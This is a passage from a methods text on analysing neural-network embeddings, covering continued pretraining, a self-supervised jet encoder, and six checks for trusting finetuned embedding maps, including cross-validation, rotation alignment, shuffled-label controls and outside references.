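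Continuing to train a pretrained encoder is a less drastic option. *DIET-CP* (2025) describes a way to do this on small datasets without labels. On medical image collections, it raised the average score of nearest-neighbour classification by 17.8 points for DINOv2 and 12.4 for DINOv3, but linear probes gained less than 5 points. Much of the information was therefore already recoverable from the frozen embeddings, and adaptation mainly made the distances between embeddings reflect it. On fine-grained images of familiar kinds, the method did not improve DINOv3 and improved DINOv2 only in nearest-neighbour classification. Adaptation seems most useful when the data differ greatly from the pretraining collection.

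Some data may have no suitable pretrained encoder. In *jBOT*, Tsoi and Rankin (2026) trained one from scratch on simulated jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. They included jets from five kinds of particle but used no labels in training. They hid some of the particles in each jet and trained the network to predict how a slowly updated copy of itself would represent them. They also altered jets in ways that shouldn't change their type, such as rotating each jet around its axis.

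Clusters corresponding to the types of jet gradually formed during training. Nearest-neighbour classification on the frozen embeddings reached about 71% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. A supervised model of the larger size reached 76%. Because the clusters formed without labels, they are good evidence that the simulated jets differ by type.

Tsoi and Rankin left out properties of whole jets, such as total momentum, because the distributions of these properties differed between the classes for reasons unrelated to the jets' internal structure. Training without labels would not have excluded such differences automatically, because it can make any regularity in the data prominent, including which hospital an X-ray came from.

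Labels can also influence the results when someone uses them to choose between runs. For a second task, detecting unfamiliar jets, Tsoi and Rankin found that the clusters varied with the randomness of training. They trained ten models with identical settings and reported the best one. This shows what the method can achieve, but someone who wants to describe a dataset should report all ten.

### Embedding only held-out items

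Six checks can make the results of finetuning on labels much easier to trust. Zhu and colleagues report two of them, a comparison with frozen embeddings and an outside reference.

The first check is to embed only items that the encoder did not train on. The simplest way is to finetune on half of the dataset and map the other half. All posts by one person should stay on the same side of the split, as should all X-rays of one patient. As the tone and topic example showed, splitting the data this way prevents the map from displaying memorised labels but does not restore the original proportions of the space.

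Cross-validation can give every item in a dataset a held-out embedding. Analysts divide the data into five parts, called folds, finetune five encoders that each leave out one fold, and embed each fold with the encoder that was not finetuned on it. Many analysts want a map of the whole dataset, but pooling the five sets of embeddings to make one produces false distances because the sets are in different coordinate systems.

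The reason is that the training loss depends on the embedding $h$ only through the scores $Wh + b$. For any rotation $R$,

$$W h = (W R^{\top})(R h)$$

so an encoder that produces $Rh$, with a correspondingly rotated output layer, makes exactly the same predictions. The labels give no reason to prefer one orientation over another, and different runs can settle on different ones.

Suppose the first fold's encoder puts praise at (2, 0) and complaints at (−2, 0), while the second fold's encoder puts praise at (0, 2) and complaints at (0, −2). Both place the two tones 4 units apart. If the analyst pools their embeddings, a praising review from the first fold is 2.83 units from both a praising review and a complaint in the second. Distances between the folds don't reflect tone, and a clustering method would find four groups instead of two. When all five encoders start from the same pretrained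 weights, their coordinates usually stay partly aligned, which makes the error smaller but harder to notice.

The first of two remedies is to calculate distances only within folds. Each fold gives its own table of distances between class means, and the analyst averages the five tables. Rotation doesn't affect distances, so RSA works on the result without alignment. The tables may still need rescaling if one encoder spreads its classes further apart than another.

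The second remedy is alignment, for analysts who need all the items on one map. They set aside some extra items that no encoder trains on and embed them with every encoder. Let $A$ and $B$ be the centred tables of these embeddings from two encoders. The rotation or reflection that brings $A$ closest to $B$ is

$$R = UV^{\top}, \quad \text{where } A^{\top}B = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

and the last expression is a singular value decomposition, which standard software provides. The analyst then applies $R$ to the rest of the first encoder's embeddings. This requires more shared items than dimensions, or a reduction to fewer dimensions first. It also can't correct differences other than orientation, so the remaining mismatch on the shared items belongs in the report.

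Scores from separately trained models are easier to pool than embeddings. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, divided comments into five folds and calculated each comment's PVI with the classifier that had not trained on it. A PVI of 0.5 bits means the same thing in every fold, even if the five classifiers use different coordinates.

### Shuffled labels and repeated runs

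Training can produce tidy clusters even from random labels, so the second check is to shuffle the labels among the training items, finetune again with the same settings, and measure the held-out items as before. The analyst still uses the real labels to form the class means. If agreement with the expert table rises as much after training on shuffled labels as after training on real ones, the real labels did not cause the gain.

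Zhu and colleagues shuffled the forum names only in a finished table of distances, which does not test what finetuning contributed. Testing that requires shuffling the labels before finetuning, with a full training run for each shuffle. Nineteen shuffles are enough for a p-value of 0.05 if the real labels give a stronger result than all of them. Even three or four would show the approximate size of the effect.

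Shuffled labels are a weak control, though, because the encoder can't learn anything from them that generalizes to new items. A stronger control is to finetune on a different set of real labels for the same items, which for the Reddit posts could be the year of posting. If training on the year also improved the forums' agreement with the expert table, the gain would come more from adapting to Reddit's language than from the forum names.

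The third check is to repeat the finetuning with different random seeds and report the spread. Repeated runs also give a better estimate when the analyst averages them. If $r$ is the correlation between two runs' results, two averages of $k$ runs each have an expected correlation of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If scores from different runs correlate at $r = 0.75$, the lower end of what Swayamdipta and colleagues reported for data maps, averaging five runs raises the reliability to 0.94. As with folds, the analyst should average distances or scores rather than the embeddings themselves, which may have different orientations in each run. Runs with different seeds can agree and still share a bias, such as the influence of the labels.

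### Checkpoints, frozen results and outside references

The fourth check is to save the encoder at several points during finetuning, including before the first step. In networks trained from scratch, structure in the photographs appeared early, even where the labels didn't reflect it, and weakened later. Computing the same measure at each checkpoint would show whether finetuning brings out a relation gradually, or first strengthens it and then erases it. In the Reddit study, this could have shown whether the agreement of 0.712 was still rising when training stopped.

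The analyst should choose the checkpoint for the main result either in advance or by its loss on held-out items. If the analyst instead picks the checkpoint that agrees best with the expert table, the table can no longer serve as an independent check on the result.

The fifth check is to report frozen and finetuned results side by side, using the same items, pooling method and distance measure. A finding that appears in both doesn't depend on finetuning. If a finding appears only after finetuning, the analyst should describe it as a pattern among the features that help to predict the labels, not as the main pattern in the data. It also helps to report which categories changed their nearest neighbour, because an overall correlation can stay high while the relation of interest reverses.

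The sixth check, comparison with a reference not used in training, is the only one that can show whether the finetuned arrangement is more accurate than the frozen one. The reference should contain information that the labels lack. A table that only sorts the 28 forums into mental health and controls would be a poor choice, because any encoder that learns to recognise the forums will tend to separate those two groups. The reference should also be prepared by people who haven't seen the embeddings, as it was in Zhu and colleagues' study. A shop that finetunes an encoder on the tone of its reviews could compare the resulting groups of complaints with its refund records, if nobody used those records to decide which reviews were complaints.
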